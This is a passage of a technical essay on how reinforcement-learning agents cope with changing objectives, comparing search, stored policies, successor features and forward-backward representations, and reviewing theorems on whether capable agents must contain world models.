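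They tried to correct both by training Chessformer further on its own games without search. After about 2,000 steps it solved 94.9% of a set of chess puzzles, up from 93.9%, while its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles gained more on puzzles but lost roughly 260 points in games, so puzzle scores are a poor measure of the gap. When the original network failed a puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71% of the time, so a search that compared only its top two moves would at least have included the right one in those cases.

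Claims that such networks play at "grandmaster level" need qualification. The 2024 transformer reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people but only 2,299 against other programs, and Miłosz and colleagues point out that no network of this kind has been tested at classical time controls. Some of these networks may also do a little look-ahead internally, in which case only the program around the network is searchless.

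All these programs have one fixed objective, to win, yet the strongest of them, including Stockfish, still search. Search is evidently still useful under a fixed objective when the situations are too varied for one network to store a good answer to each.

### How search and the stored policy improve each other

AlphaZero and its relatives get their stored policies from search. At each step down the tree, the program takes the move with the highest value of

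$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}.$$

Here $P(a)$ is the probability that the stored policy gives to move $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the average value of the continuations tried after that move. $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, $N$ is the number of times it has visited the position, and $c$ is a constant, which Braun sets to 1.5. At first the policy largely determines where the search goes. As a move collects visits, its second term shrinks and $Q(a)$ counts for more.

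Braun gives the example of a move that wins a pawn. The network may initially give it the highest probability. The search then finds a dangerous reply, $Q$ falls, and the remaining visits go to a safer move. Afterward, the network trains to reproduce the shares of visits, so it gives the safer move a higher initial probability in similar positions. It also trains to predict who won the game. Each new search starts from the improved policy and values.

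*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that each round improves the policy only if the value estimates are accurate enough, because the search concentrates its visits on the moves with the highest estimated value. If the estimates were badly wrong, the search could concentrate on weak moves, and the network would learn from those visits.

Hamrick and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of search ends up in the stored policy. They scored agents on a scale from 0% for a random policy to 100% for full MuZero, and took the median over the eight tasks. Without any search at test time, an agent trained with one-step lookahead scored 46.7%, and an agent trained with full search scored 90.3%. For most of these tasks, then, search was mainly useful for training a good policy, which could afterward be used without search.

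The training cycle puts little pressure on the network to become perfect. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) tested AlphaZero on a game small enough to check every legal position. AlphaZero played optimally with search and considerably worse without it. The proposed explanation is that the network only has to be good enough for many simulations to average out to a strong move, and that search keeps play within a limited set of positions, so the network may do badly outside them.

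A change of situation can similarly widen the gap even when the objective stays the same. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Pacman game and tested them in unfamiliar ones. Search with a perfect simulator recovered some of the lost performance, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But the improvement leveled off far below the score of an agent trained on the new mazes, and very long searches reduced performance again. The search still depended on stored values and a stored policy, which were inaccurate in the new mazes.

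### Refining a first answer

Semi-amortized methods also combine the two approaches, but they improve a learned guess without using a search tree. Cremer and colleagues describe work by Krishnan, Liang and Hoffman, who trained variational autoencoders this way on sparse, high-dimensional data. Starting the optimizer from the encoder's output improved training. Krishnan and colleagues attributed this to the encoder being close to random early in training, when its uncorrected output does the most harm.

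Suppose such a method starts from the straight line's output, and each refining step moves the output halfway to the best output, which divides the loss by four. Under the original objective, the line's average loss is 2/9 before any refining. Starting from an output of 0 for every input, the loss is 5⅔ and takes three steps to fall below 2/9, so the learned guess saves three steps. Under the new objective, starting from 0 still takes three steps, but the old line starts with a loss of 22 and takes four, so it is now a worse starting point than 0. The method recovers only if every step uses the new objective. If the optimizer still uses the old one, more steps only bring the output closer to the old answers.

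### Which parts of a hybrid survive a new objective

If the rules of chess stayed the same but both players tried to get checkmated, a program like AlphaZero could keep its rules and search procedure, and a programmer could reverse the scoring of finished games in one line of code. The stored policy and values would both be out of date, but they would cause different problems.

A stale policy mostly slows the search down. Suppose it gives a good move a probability of 1%, and another move looks better by 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. By the formula above, with $c$ at 1.5, the search needs more than 1,000 visits before it first tries the good move. At a probability of 30%, it would need about five. A long enough search will still try the good move, because the term for a neglected move keeps growing.

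Stale values are more serious because they determine the score of every unfinished line of play, and further visits don't correct that score. Reversing their sign doesn't fix the problem. If White has a king and queen against a lone king, the old value for White is close to 1, and reversing it gives −1. But a lone king can't checkmate anyone, and White can avoid giving checkmate, so the position is roughly a draw under the new objective. The old value assumed that both sides would keep playing to win. A search could do without the old values only if it reached the end of the game, which is rarely possible in chess.

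Planners in robotics face the same problem at the horizon. To plan $H$ steps ahead, a planner can choose the actions that maximize

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h r_g(s_h, a_h) + \gamma^H V_g(s_H),$$

where $r_g$ is the reward under objective $g$, $V_g$ is a stored value for the state where the plan stops, and $\gamma$ is a discount, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The stored value saves search because it stands in for everything after step $H$. But someone who swaps in a new reward leaves the old $V_g$ in place. Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022), in *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, note that adding a value function in this way sacrifices the flexibility to exchange the reward.

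A simulated robot first played with blocks without any task, choosing actions whose results its world model could not yet predict well, to gather data for improving the model. The researchers then supplied reward functions for tasks such as stacking and throwing, and the planner carried out these tasks with no further training. The drawback is that the planner cannot account for rewards beyond its horizon.

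A longer horizon also limits the harm from a stale value. If $V_g$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ for the new objective, the score of any plan is wrong by at most $\gamma^H \varepsilon$, so the chosen plan can fall short of the best one by at most $2\gamma^H \varepsilon$. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, this bound is about $1.2\varepsilon$ for a horizon of 10 and $0.15\varepsilon$ for a horizon of 50. The longer horizon requires the planner to search five times as far ahead, using a model that stays accurate throughout.

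Even the world model may be less reusable than it looks. Hamrick and colleagues explain that MuZero's model is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies. This training doesn't require the model to represent anything that doesn't affect those predictions, and a new objective might depend on information it left out. By contrast, Sancaktar and colleagues trained their model to predict the movements of the robot and the objects, which matter for many tasks.

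A hybrid can rebuild its outdated parts by running its cycle of search and training under the new objective. Braun's chess program took 2.5 days on eight graphics processors to do this from random weights, and its first searches had almost no useful guidance.

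## Algorithms that store solutions for many objectives at once

An agent with a policy for one objective has to rebuild that policy when the objective changes, and an agent that searches has to search at every decision. Several algorithms avoid both. Before they are given an objective, they learn something they can quickly turn into a policy for any objective in a large family.

A usable algorithm has to exploit what the solutions for different objectives have in common, because there are too many objectives to solve each one separately. An agent could in principle list every possible reward function to some precision and learn the best policy for each in advance, as Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) point out in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* But with only 100 states and ten possible rewards for each, the list would have $10^{100}$ entries.

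### Goal-conditioned policies

A goal-conditioned policy is a network with two inputs, the current state and a goal. In each training episode, the agent receives a different goal, such as a place to reach, and a reward for reaching it. A goal-conditioned value function also takes a goal as input and is trained in the same way, but it estimates how much reward an action will bring under that goal. Practice with one goal helps with others, because the way to a distant place often runs through nearer ones. After training, a user can redirect the agent by changing the goal input.

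The goal input also limits which objectives a user can express. If every training goal was a single place, the user cannot enter a reward for moving fast, or for reaching the kitchen while staying off the carpet. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) gives weighted combinations of targets as another example of an objective that such an input cannot express. Designers can train on a wider family of goals, but they must choose it before training.

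### Storing future visits instead of value

A value function mixes two kinds of information: where a policy leads and how much reward is there. In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed storing only where the policy leads, in what he called the successor representation. (Psychologists have since tested it as a model of how people learn.) For each state $s'$, the agent stores how often it expects to enter $s'$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. Later visits count for less, according to the discount $\gamma$:

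$$M^{\pi}(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{s_{t+1}=s'\} \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

The term in bold is 1 if the agent enters $s'$ at that step and 0 otherwise. The value of the policy under a reward function $r$ is then a weighted sum:

$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s,a,s')\, r(s').$$

The reward appears only in the second formula, so a new reward leaves everything in $M^\pi$ correct.

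Suppose a rat at a fork can go left into room L, where the run ends, or right into room M and from there into room R. It has stored one policy for each route, with a discount factor of 0.9. Entering L gives a reward of 1, and entering M gives none.

| Stored policy | Visits to L | Visits to M | Visits to R | Value if R = 0.5 | Value if R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter L | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
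| Enter M, then R | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.8 |

When R is worth 0.5, the rat goes left. When told that R is now worth 2, it multiplies the same stored visits by the new rewards and goes right, without simulating a route or retraining anything.

When the rat decides, it compares two options by looking up the consequences of each, whereas a planner would work them out step by step. The lookup is accurate only if the stored visits match the maze's current layout. If someone rebuilds the maze so that M leads back to the fork, the stored 0.9 is wrong under every objective.

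Most environments have too many states for a table of visits. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) therefore describe each step by a short list of features, $\phi$, in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r = \phi^\top w$, then

$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\phi_{t+1}\Big]^{\top} w = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^\top w.$$

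The stored vector $\psi^\pi$ holds the successor features, which are discounted totals of each feature under the policy. The weights $w$ express the objective. For an animal that is sometimes hungry and sometimes thirsty, the features could be food and water, and the weights would change through the day. For a factory with a stable production line, the features could be the goods it makes, and the weights their current prices.

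An event that no feature records cannot affect the value. Suppose the rat's features record only which room it enters, and a new objective gives a reward of 2 for entering R when a light is on and 0 when it is off. R has a single weight, so the rat must value R the same in both cases. If the light is on half the time, the best-fitting weight is 1, and the rat values R at 1 even when it can see that the light is off.

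### Choosing among stored policies

An agent with several stored policies can do better than pick one and follow it. Generalized policy improvement chooses

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}_r(s,a).$$

At each step, the agent scores every available action by the best return that any stored policy could get afterward, then takes the action with the highest score. With successor features, this takes little computation because evaluating each policy under a new objective requires only one multiplication.

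Suppose a fourth room, U, opens off M, and no stored policy enters it. Let R be worth 2 and U be worth 10. At the fork, the rat compares 1 for going left with 1.8 for going right, so it enters M. There it compares 2 for entering R with 10 for entering U, and enters U. Its return, discounted to the fork, is 9, more than either stored policy could achieve.

If R is worth 0.5 again, the rat values going left at the fork at 1 and going right at 0.45, because no stored policy continues from M to U. It goes left and misses the reward of 9. A planner that looked two steps ahead would have found that reward, but the rat looks only one action ahead and can only assume that it will then follow a policy it already has.

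Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how much this rule can lose. Suppose that each stored policy is optimal for some earlier objective, with weights $w_j$, and that the new objective has weights $w$. If $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of a feature vector and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the computed values, then

$$Q^{*}_r(s,a) - Q^{\pi}_r(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \epsilon\Big).$$

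The bound on the loss grows with the distance between the new objective and the nearest earlier one. It does not depend on how often the objective changes, so frequent changes threaten this algorithm's performance only if the new objectives are unlike earlier ones. The bound can be very loose. Suppose one of the rat's two original policies is optimal for rewards of 1 in L and 0.5 in R, and the other is optimal for rewards of 0 in L and 1 in R. When the rewards become 1 in L and 2 in R, the nearest earlier objective is about 1.41 away, and the bound allows a loss of about 28, but the actual loss is zero. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that the features cannot express exactly.

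Barreto and colleagues tested the method on an agent that collects objects in four connected rooms. They drew new rewards for the three classes of object every 20,000 steps, giving a sequence of 250 objectives. The agent's average return was more than twice that of a method that reuses old policies differently, whose return was about twice that of Q-learning. The agent was still learning new successor features for each objective, so the result partly reflects a better starting point for learning. In a second test, a simulated arm trained on four target positions also improved on eight others for which it had no dedicated policy.

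### Forward-backward representations

Covering a varied family of objectives takes a long list of stored policies, and someone has to supply the features. Forward-backward representations, introduced by Touati and Ollivier, learn the features from data and replace the list with a continuous range of policies. Each policy $\pi_z$ has a label $z$, a vector of $d$ numbers called a task vector.

The agent first collects transitions, which are records of a state, an action and the next state, without any rewards. It uses them to train two networks. The forward network $F(s,a,z)$ describes where the agent will tend to go if it takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi_z$. The backward network $B(s')$ describes a state that the agent might reach. Both outputs have $d$ numbers, and training adjusts them so that

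$$F(s,a,z)^\top B(s') \approx \frac{M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')}{\rho(s')},$$

where $\rho(s')$ is the share of the training data that comes from state $s'$. The policies come from the forward network:

$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

This definition is circular, since $F$ has to predict the behavior of policies that $F$ itself defines. Training therefore corrects the networks gradually until the two conditions agree. It keeps drawing random task vectors, so the agent in effect practices for constantly changing objectives.

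When a reward function arrives, the agent takes a sample of states from its training data, computes the new reward for each, and averages the backward vectors weighted by those rewards:

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[r(s)\,B(s)\big].$$

From then on, the agent follows $\pi_{z_r}$. If the objective is to reach one state, $z_r$ is the backward vector of that state, and subtracting the backward vectors of other states penalizes the agent for visiting them.

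Putting the approximation for $M$ into the earlier formula for value shows why this works:

$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')\,r(s') = F(s,a,z)^\top z_r.$$

For $z = z_r$, the policy $\pi_{z_r}$ maximizes the right-hand side, so it always takes the best action according to its own value function and is therefore optimal. Touati and Ollivier prove that a perfectly trained pair of networks gives an optimal policy for every bounded reward function. If the product of the networks is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, the policy falls short of the optimal return by at most $3\varepsilon\, r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value.

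Robots have too many possible actions to compare them all, so in practice a third network learns to output the best action directly from $s$ and $z$, and the agent doesn't compare options at run time. This network is a goal-conditioned policy whose second input, $z$, can represent rewards as well as places.

Touati and colleagues tested the method on 13 simulated control tasks. With good training data, it reached 85% of the score of TD3, a standard algorithm that learned from the same data with the rewards included. They also tested successor features with ten automatic ways of choosing the features, most of which gave inconsistent results.

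### Humanoid controllers

Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a body that is much harder to control in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*. Their model, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated human figure with 23 powered body parts. It learned by practicing without task rewards, while an added training term encouraged movements similar to those in 29 hours of recorded human motion. The researchers then gave it 45 reward functions, such as moving in some direction or raising an arm, and 50 poses to reach.

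| Method | Training | Average return on rewards | Poses reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Separate for each objective | 249.7 | 98% |
| Goal-conditioned TD3 | Once, for all poses | | 44% |
| Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | Once, for rewards and poses | 151.7 | 48% |
| Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters | Once, for rewards and poses | 179.9 | 66% |

The smaller model took about ten seconds to switch to a new reward function, with seven spent computing rewards for the sampled states and three computing the task vector. Running a 300-step episode took another two seconds. A planner that used the simulator scored somewhat higher but needed at least half an hour. An agent can therefore switch objectives quickly without runtime search, as long as the new objective belongs to the family that training covered. Sharing one model across the family also reduces the experience needed for training.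 Tirinzoni and colleagues trained the smaller model for 30 million simulator steps, the same number they report for each algorithm that learned by interaction. By that measure, training 45 separate policies would take 45 times as much experience.

These algorithms have a larger amortization gap. One network that serves every objective does much worse than networks trained separately, though the larger model closes part of the difference. The gap in return also overstates the practical loss, partly because Meta Motivo gives up some reward by moving more like a person. When 50 people compared video clips, they judged that Meta Motivo and TD3 accomplished the reward tasks about equally often, and they found Meta Motivo more humanlike in 83% of cases.

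*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar controller that runs on a real robot, the Unitree G1. A user can give it a pose, a motion to copy or a reward function, and can add rewards together to make it, for example, walk backward with its arms raised. In simulation, Li and colleagues compared it with an idealized version that could read the full state of the body and faced no random variation in the physics. The version for the real robot was 2.5% worse at copying motions, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse on rewards. They attribute the large drop on rewards partly to reward functions that give nothing for a near miss. They also suspect that a small sample of states gives an unreliable task vector, since repeating the calculation with a new sample sometimes produced a very poor policy.

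With a 4 kg weight attached to the robot's torso, the task vector for standing on one leg led to a collision within five seconds. A search in simulation then found a better task vector without changing the networks, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. The weight had changed the dynamics and made the stored predictions wrong, but another policy in the stored range still worked. Searching over task vectors is much easier than searching over sequences of movements for 29 joints.

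### Objectives outside the family

BFM-Zero also provides a real example of a missing feature. Its features describe the body relative to itself and leave out where the robot is and which way it faces, so no task vector can send it to a particular spot on the floor. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in *BeJEPA*, which controls the same robot using features that include position and heading. They also retrained BFM-Zero with position and heading as inputs, but this was evidently not enough without a good way to learn from them. On 20-second motions, the robot's body was off by an average of 573 mm with the retrained BFM-Zero and 278 mm with BeJEPA.

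BeJEPA also had a timing problem, because its stored predictions favor getting close to a target and staying there, while copying a motion requires reaching each pose at a set moment. To cover what the stored predictions did not express, Yan and colleagues added a planner that looks a short way ahead with a learned world model and adjusts the policy's actions. This cut the average lag from 95 to 21 milliseconds and the position error to 220 mm. By changing the planner's objective, they could also emphasize the body's horizontal position or the angle of the wrists without retraining. Planning without the learned policy did badly on distant goals, because the world model was reliable only over short stretches.

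Learned features still limit which objectives an agent can represent. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that forward-backward representations can in theory represent any reward function if the task vector is long enough. Touati and colleagues explain that with a vector of $d$ numbers, the policies are exactly optimal only for a $d$-dimensional family of rewards. Suppose that the backward network gives the same vector to two equally common states, and a new objective's only rewards are 1 in one state and −1 in the other. Their contributions to the task vector $z_r$ cancel, so $z_r$ is zero and the agent has no information about what to do. Touati and Ollivier found that the method tends to blur rewards between nearby places in this way but preserves long-range behavior. In their experiments, about 100 numbers were enough for navigation.

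These algorithms also depend on what the agent experienced in training. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) removed every leftward move from the data for a simple navigation problem with two targets. The forward-backward agent overestimated the value of the moves it had never seen and reached neither target. A version that lowers its estimates for such moves reached both. Meta Motivo performs poorly on movements far from the human recordings it was trained on, such as movements on the ground. It also observes only its own body, so it cannot carry out objectives that involve objects or navigating a building.

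Finally, an agent can compute a task vector quickly only if it can find out what the reward would be in many states. A programmer who writes the reward as a formula can apply it to stored states in seconds. If a person instead expresses approval or disapproval as a robot acts, the robot has to try things and observe the response. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, 2026) points out that most current methods assume the agent already has examples of states with their rewards. It proposes exploring with the stored policies themselves, choosing those that most reduce uncertainty about the reward. The agent can then still avoid retraining, but it has to spend time acting before it knows which stored policy to use.

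## Theorems on what an agent serving many objectives must know

Successor features and forward-backward representations serve many objectives by storing predictions of where each policy leads. A goal-conditioned policy need not store such predictions explicitly, but several theorems show that any agent that does well on enough objectives must contain information about how its world works. A planner needs the same information, so these theorems seem to support the hypothesis that changing objectives favor search.

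### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". In their setup, a regulator observes the state of a system and acts, and the state and the action together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes the outcome's entropy. They prove that a good regulator with no unnecessary randomness always responds to the same state with the same action. If it sometimes responded to the same state with actions that led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome was already more common.

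Conant and Ashby call this fixed mapping from states to actions a model of the system. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a model usually means a reconstruction of the system's variables or structure from information about them. Under the theorem, a regulator that copied the state to its output would count as a model. So would one that ignored the state, if a single action worked best everywhere. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the theorem leaves out good regulators with unnecessary randomness.

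A commenter on the forum post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) points out that low entropy is also a strange standard for regulation, because it doesn't specify what the outcome should be. A heater that kept every room at 60 °C would meet it perfectly. An ordinary thermostat models nothing, yet it holds whatever temperature the user sets. The post's author replied that the theorem is a toy model meant for studying agents, not for building better thermostats.

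A thermostat has many objectives, one for each setting of its dial. A single rule, to heat when the room is colder than the setting, serves all of them, so having many objectives does not by itself require a world model. In a different theorem that covers such cases, Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. But those beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation, and they can be trivial.

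### Keeping what any task might need

Wentworth's repair adds a delay between observing and acting. The agent makes an observation, keeps some of it in memory, then learns which task it faces and chooses an action. If the agent needs to save memory, it should keep everything that any of the tasks might require and discard the rest.

Suppose a rat glimpses a room with food on the left or right, water on the left or right, and walls that are gray or white. All eight combinations are equally likely. Later, in the dark, it becomes either hungry or thirsty and has to turn left or right.

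| What the rat remembers | Memory | Correct turns when hungry | Correct turns when thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |
| Side of the food | 1 bit | 100% | 50% |
| Sides of the food and water | 2 bits | 100% | 100% |
| Both sides and the wall color | 3 bits | 100% | 100% |

A rat that only gets hungry needs one bit of memory, for the side the food is on, and a rat that also gets thirsty needs two. Neither needs to remember the wall color. With less than two bits, the second rat would store the same record for two rooms that require opposite turns to reach the food or the water.

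With only these two tasks, the rat can still forget how sure it is. If the evidence gives a 90% chance that the food is on the left in one room and a 60% chance in another, a hungry rat goes left in both. A third task might offer a choice between looking for the food and taking a guaranteed snack worth three-quarters as much. The rat should look for the food at 90% and take the snack at 60%, so it has to remember which room it saw. Wentworth proves that if the tasks are varied enough, the smallest memory that allows optimal decisions holds exactly the posterior, which is the probability of each possible state given the observation. "Varied enough" means that for any two different posteriors, at least one task has different best actions.

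The theorem therefore requires four conditions: optimal decisions, information that arrives before the task, a penalty on memory use, and varied tasks. If the rat could look at the room again after becoming thirsty, it would not have to remember the water.

An optimal rat must remember the same things however often each task arises, but the frequency of a task affects how much a rat loses by forgetting. If the rat is thirsty on one day in a hundred and forgets which side the water is on, it makes an average of one wrong turn in 200 days. The memory need not resemble a map. The rat could instead store a policy with one entry for each task, "left when hungry, right when thirsty", which takes the same two bits as "food on the left, water on the right".

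### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

While Wentworth's result is about knowing the current state, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about knowing what actions do. The agent is a goal-conditioned policy in an environment with finitely many states, which it observes fully. The probabilities of moving between states never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice among several sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. On every goal of depth at most $n$, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works or learned.

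An observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities by offering the agent carefully chosen goals. Suppose that a robot can push a heavy door, which opens on 30% of pushes. The observer asks it to do one of two things:

- press a blue button, then have the door open at most $r$ times in ten pushes;
- press a red button, then have the door open more than $r$ times in ten pushes.

A competent robot presses the button for the likelier result. With $r = 2$, the probability that the door opens at most twice is 38%, so the robot presses red. With $r = 3$, the probability that it opens at most three times is 65%, so the robot presses blue. The observer can infer from this switch, without seeing the door move, that the median number of openings is three, so the door opens on between 26% and 36% of pushes. With 100 pushes, the switch would narrow the range to between 29.6% and 30.6%.

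An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong place, which makes the estimate less precise. Richens and colleagues prove that for a transition with true probability $P$ and estimate $\hat P$,

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the door, with $P = 0.3$, the formula gives these largest possible errors:

| Depth of goals | Agent at least 90% as successful as the best | Agent at least 10% as successful as the best |
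|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

Even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if it maintains its modest success rate on very long goals. Rare events are an exception, because the error bound can exceed the probability being estimated. For a transition with probability 0.001, the better agent's error bound at depth 100 is about 0.005, five times that probability, so the agent could be ignorant of many rare events and still qualify.

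The theorem gives no useful bound for a depth of 1, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that no other method could give one. If an agent only has to reach a goal state with its next action, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. With two actions available, it would make the same choice whether their chances of success were 60% and 50% or 90% and 10%. An agent could therefore serve a huge number of immediate objectives perfectly and reveal no transition probability. The number of objectives matters less than whether they require planning over several steps.

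Richens and colleagues trained agents on random movements through an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. None of the agents met the theorem's assumption, because each failed completely on some goals. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

### Average performance and hidden states

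*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves theorems about agents that, like real ones, fail at some tasks, choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. The paper calls these results selection theorems, meaning that an agent must have a certain internal structure to perform well on a set of tasks. The term does not refer to how training or evolution would find that structure.

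The proofs treat predictions as bets. Suppose that an event has probability $p$, the agent bets for or against it, and $m = |p - \tfrac12|$ is how far the event is from an even chance. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability $w$, its regret, the fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible, is

$$\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

For an event with a probability of 80%, always betting the wrong way gives a regret of 75%. An agent with a regret of 3% can therefore make the worse bet at most 4% of the time. For an event with a probability of 51%, always betting the wrong way gives a regret of only about 4%, so good performance is weak evidence that the agent can predict close calls.

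In fully observed environments, an observer can again recover the transition probabilities by offering goals like the robot's, but a guarantee on average performance gives a weaker result. Part of the error shrinks as goals get deeper, but the rest depends only on the average regret. With a regret of 3%, one version of Nayebi's bound leaves an error of up to 0.045 at any depth. Richens and colleagues avoid this remaining error because they require the agent to maintain its success rate on every goal, whereas an agent with a good average can fail completely on a few.

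When the agent cannot see the full state, it also has to remember its history. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent that gives them the same memory must do badly on at least one. This extends the argument about the forgetful rat to agents that are good only on average. Nayebi also shows that an agent's memory must distinguish hidden conditions that reverse the best bet, if the tests depend on them often enough.

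Simple bets do not reveal everything an agent would need to predict, because an agent that assigns a hidden state a probability of 60% makes the same bets as one that assigns it 90%. Nayebi's remedy is to have the agent choose between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and to vary that chance. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, a perfect agent's choices reveal the probability of an event to within about 0.05.

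These results hold only if the tests include some confident bets in each direction, because otherwise an agent could do well by always giving the same answer. They also require the agent to know only the distinctions that the tests check, so an agent whose tests never involve the weather does not need to know anything about it. Two other papers extend the original theorem to partly hidden environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) needs a narrower range of goals than that theorem, while Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* assumes that the environment can return to its starting point.

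### The cost of learning without a known objective

An agent that does not know its future objectives also has to gather more data. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) calculate how much more. Their agent first explores an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions in episodes of $H$ steps, without seeing rewards. It then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and has to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one without collecting more data.

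For one known reward, the number of episodes needed grows as $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Jin and colleagues prove that preparing for every possible reward takes at least on the order of $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes, $S$ times as many. With 1,000 states, preparing for every objective takes about 1,000 times as much data as learning one.

The extra factor of $S$ comes from how much the agent has to know about each action. With a single reward, it needs to estimate only the average value of the states that might follow each action. With an unknown reward, any of those states might turn out to be valuable, so the agent needs to estimate the probability of each. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly traces the factor to an error bound that has to hold for all rewards at once.

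Preparing for a long but finite list of objectives takes much less data than preparing for every possible objective. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2020) gives an algorithm whose data requirement grows with $S \log N$ for $N$ reward functions. For a million rewards, $\log N$ is about 14, compared with the factor of 1,000 for covering every possible reward in the example.

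Exploring once for every possible reward would start to save data, compared with learning each objective from scratch, after roughly $S$ different objectives. This threshold is optimistic because the number of episodes that Jin and colleagues' algorithm needs grows with $H^5$ instead of $H^2$, a factor of 1,000 for ten-step episodes. Repeated objectives also don't count toward the threshold, so an agent that keeps switching between the same two would never reach it.

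Their algorithm learns ways to reach every state that is not extremely hard to reach, then uses them to collect data and estimate a world model. When a reward arrives, a planner computes a policy from the model. One of the planners they suggest is value iteration, a form of background planning that works backward from the last step and stores the best action for every state, so the result doesn't necessarily favor runtime search.

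### From a world model to search

Richens and colleagues published their theorem in conference proceedings as *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes the result better than "need". They say explicitly that they prove the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning. Suppose someone searched for the best action for every goal and history in a small environment and wrote the answers in a table. An agent that only looked up entries in the table would pass every test. An observer could recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, but the observer would do all the computation needed to turn those choices into a model.

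*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also points out that this family of theorems constrains inputs and outputs but not the structure between them. Wentworth's stronger version does constrain what the agent stores, but only up to a change of encoding, so the agent could be storing either a map or a list of answers. To find out whether a trained network searches, researchers therefore have to examine the network itself.

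*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that using a world model to make decisions, as search does, cannot lead to better decisions than the best direct mapping from the same information to actions. The model's predictions are a function of the information the agent gave it, so they add no evidence. But the theorem does not hold network size equal, so a direct mapping that performs as well as a planner may be far too large to store or too hard to learn.

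Memory limits are therefore a better argument for search than the theorems alone. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for any non-constant reward contains $n \log m$ bits of information about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits. A full world model of this environment has 1,900 independent probabilities, which take 19,000 bits at ten bits each. For one fixed objective, the policy is about 400 times smaller than the model. For thousands of objectives whose policies have little in common, storing the model takes less memory than storing the policies.

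An agent that keeps only the model has to compute a policy whenever a new objective arrives. Whether it should then store that policy or search at each decision depends on the break-even reuse. The frequency of change matters only in this choice, since none of the theorems includes a rate at which objectives change. The argument also assumes that the policies have little in common, which is false wherever forward-backward representations work well.

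## Arguments about whether training produces a general search

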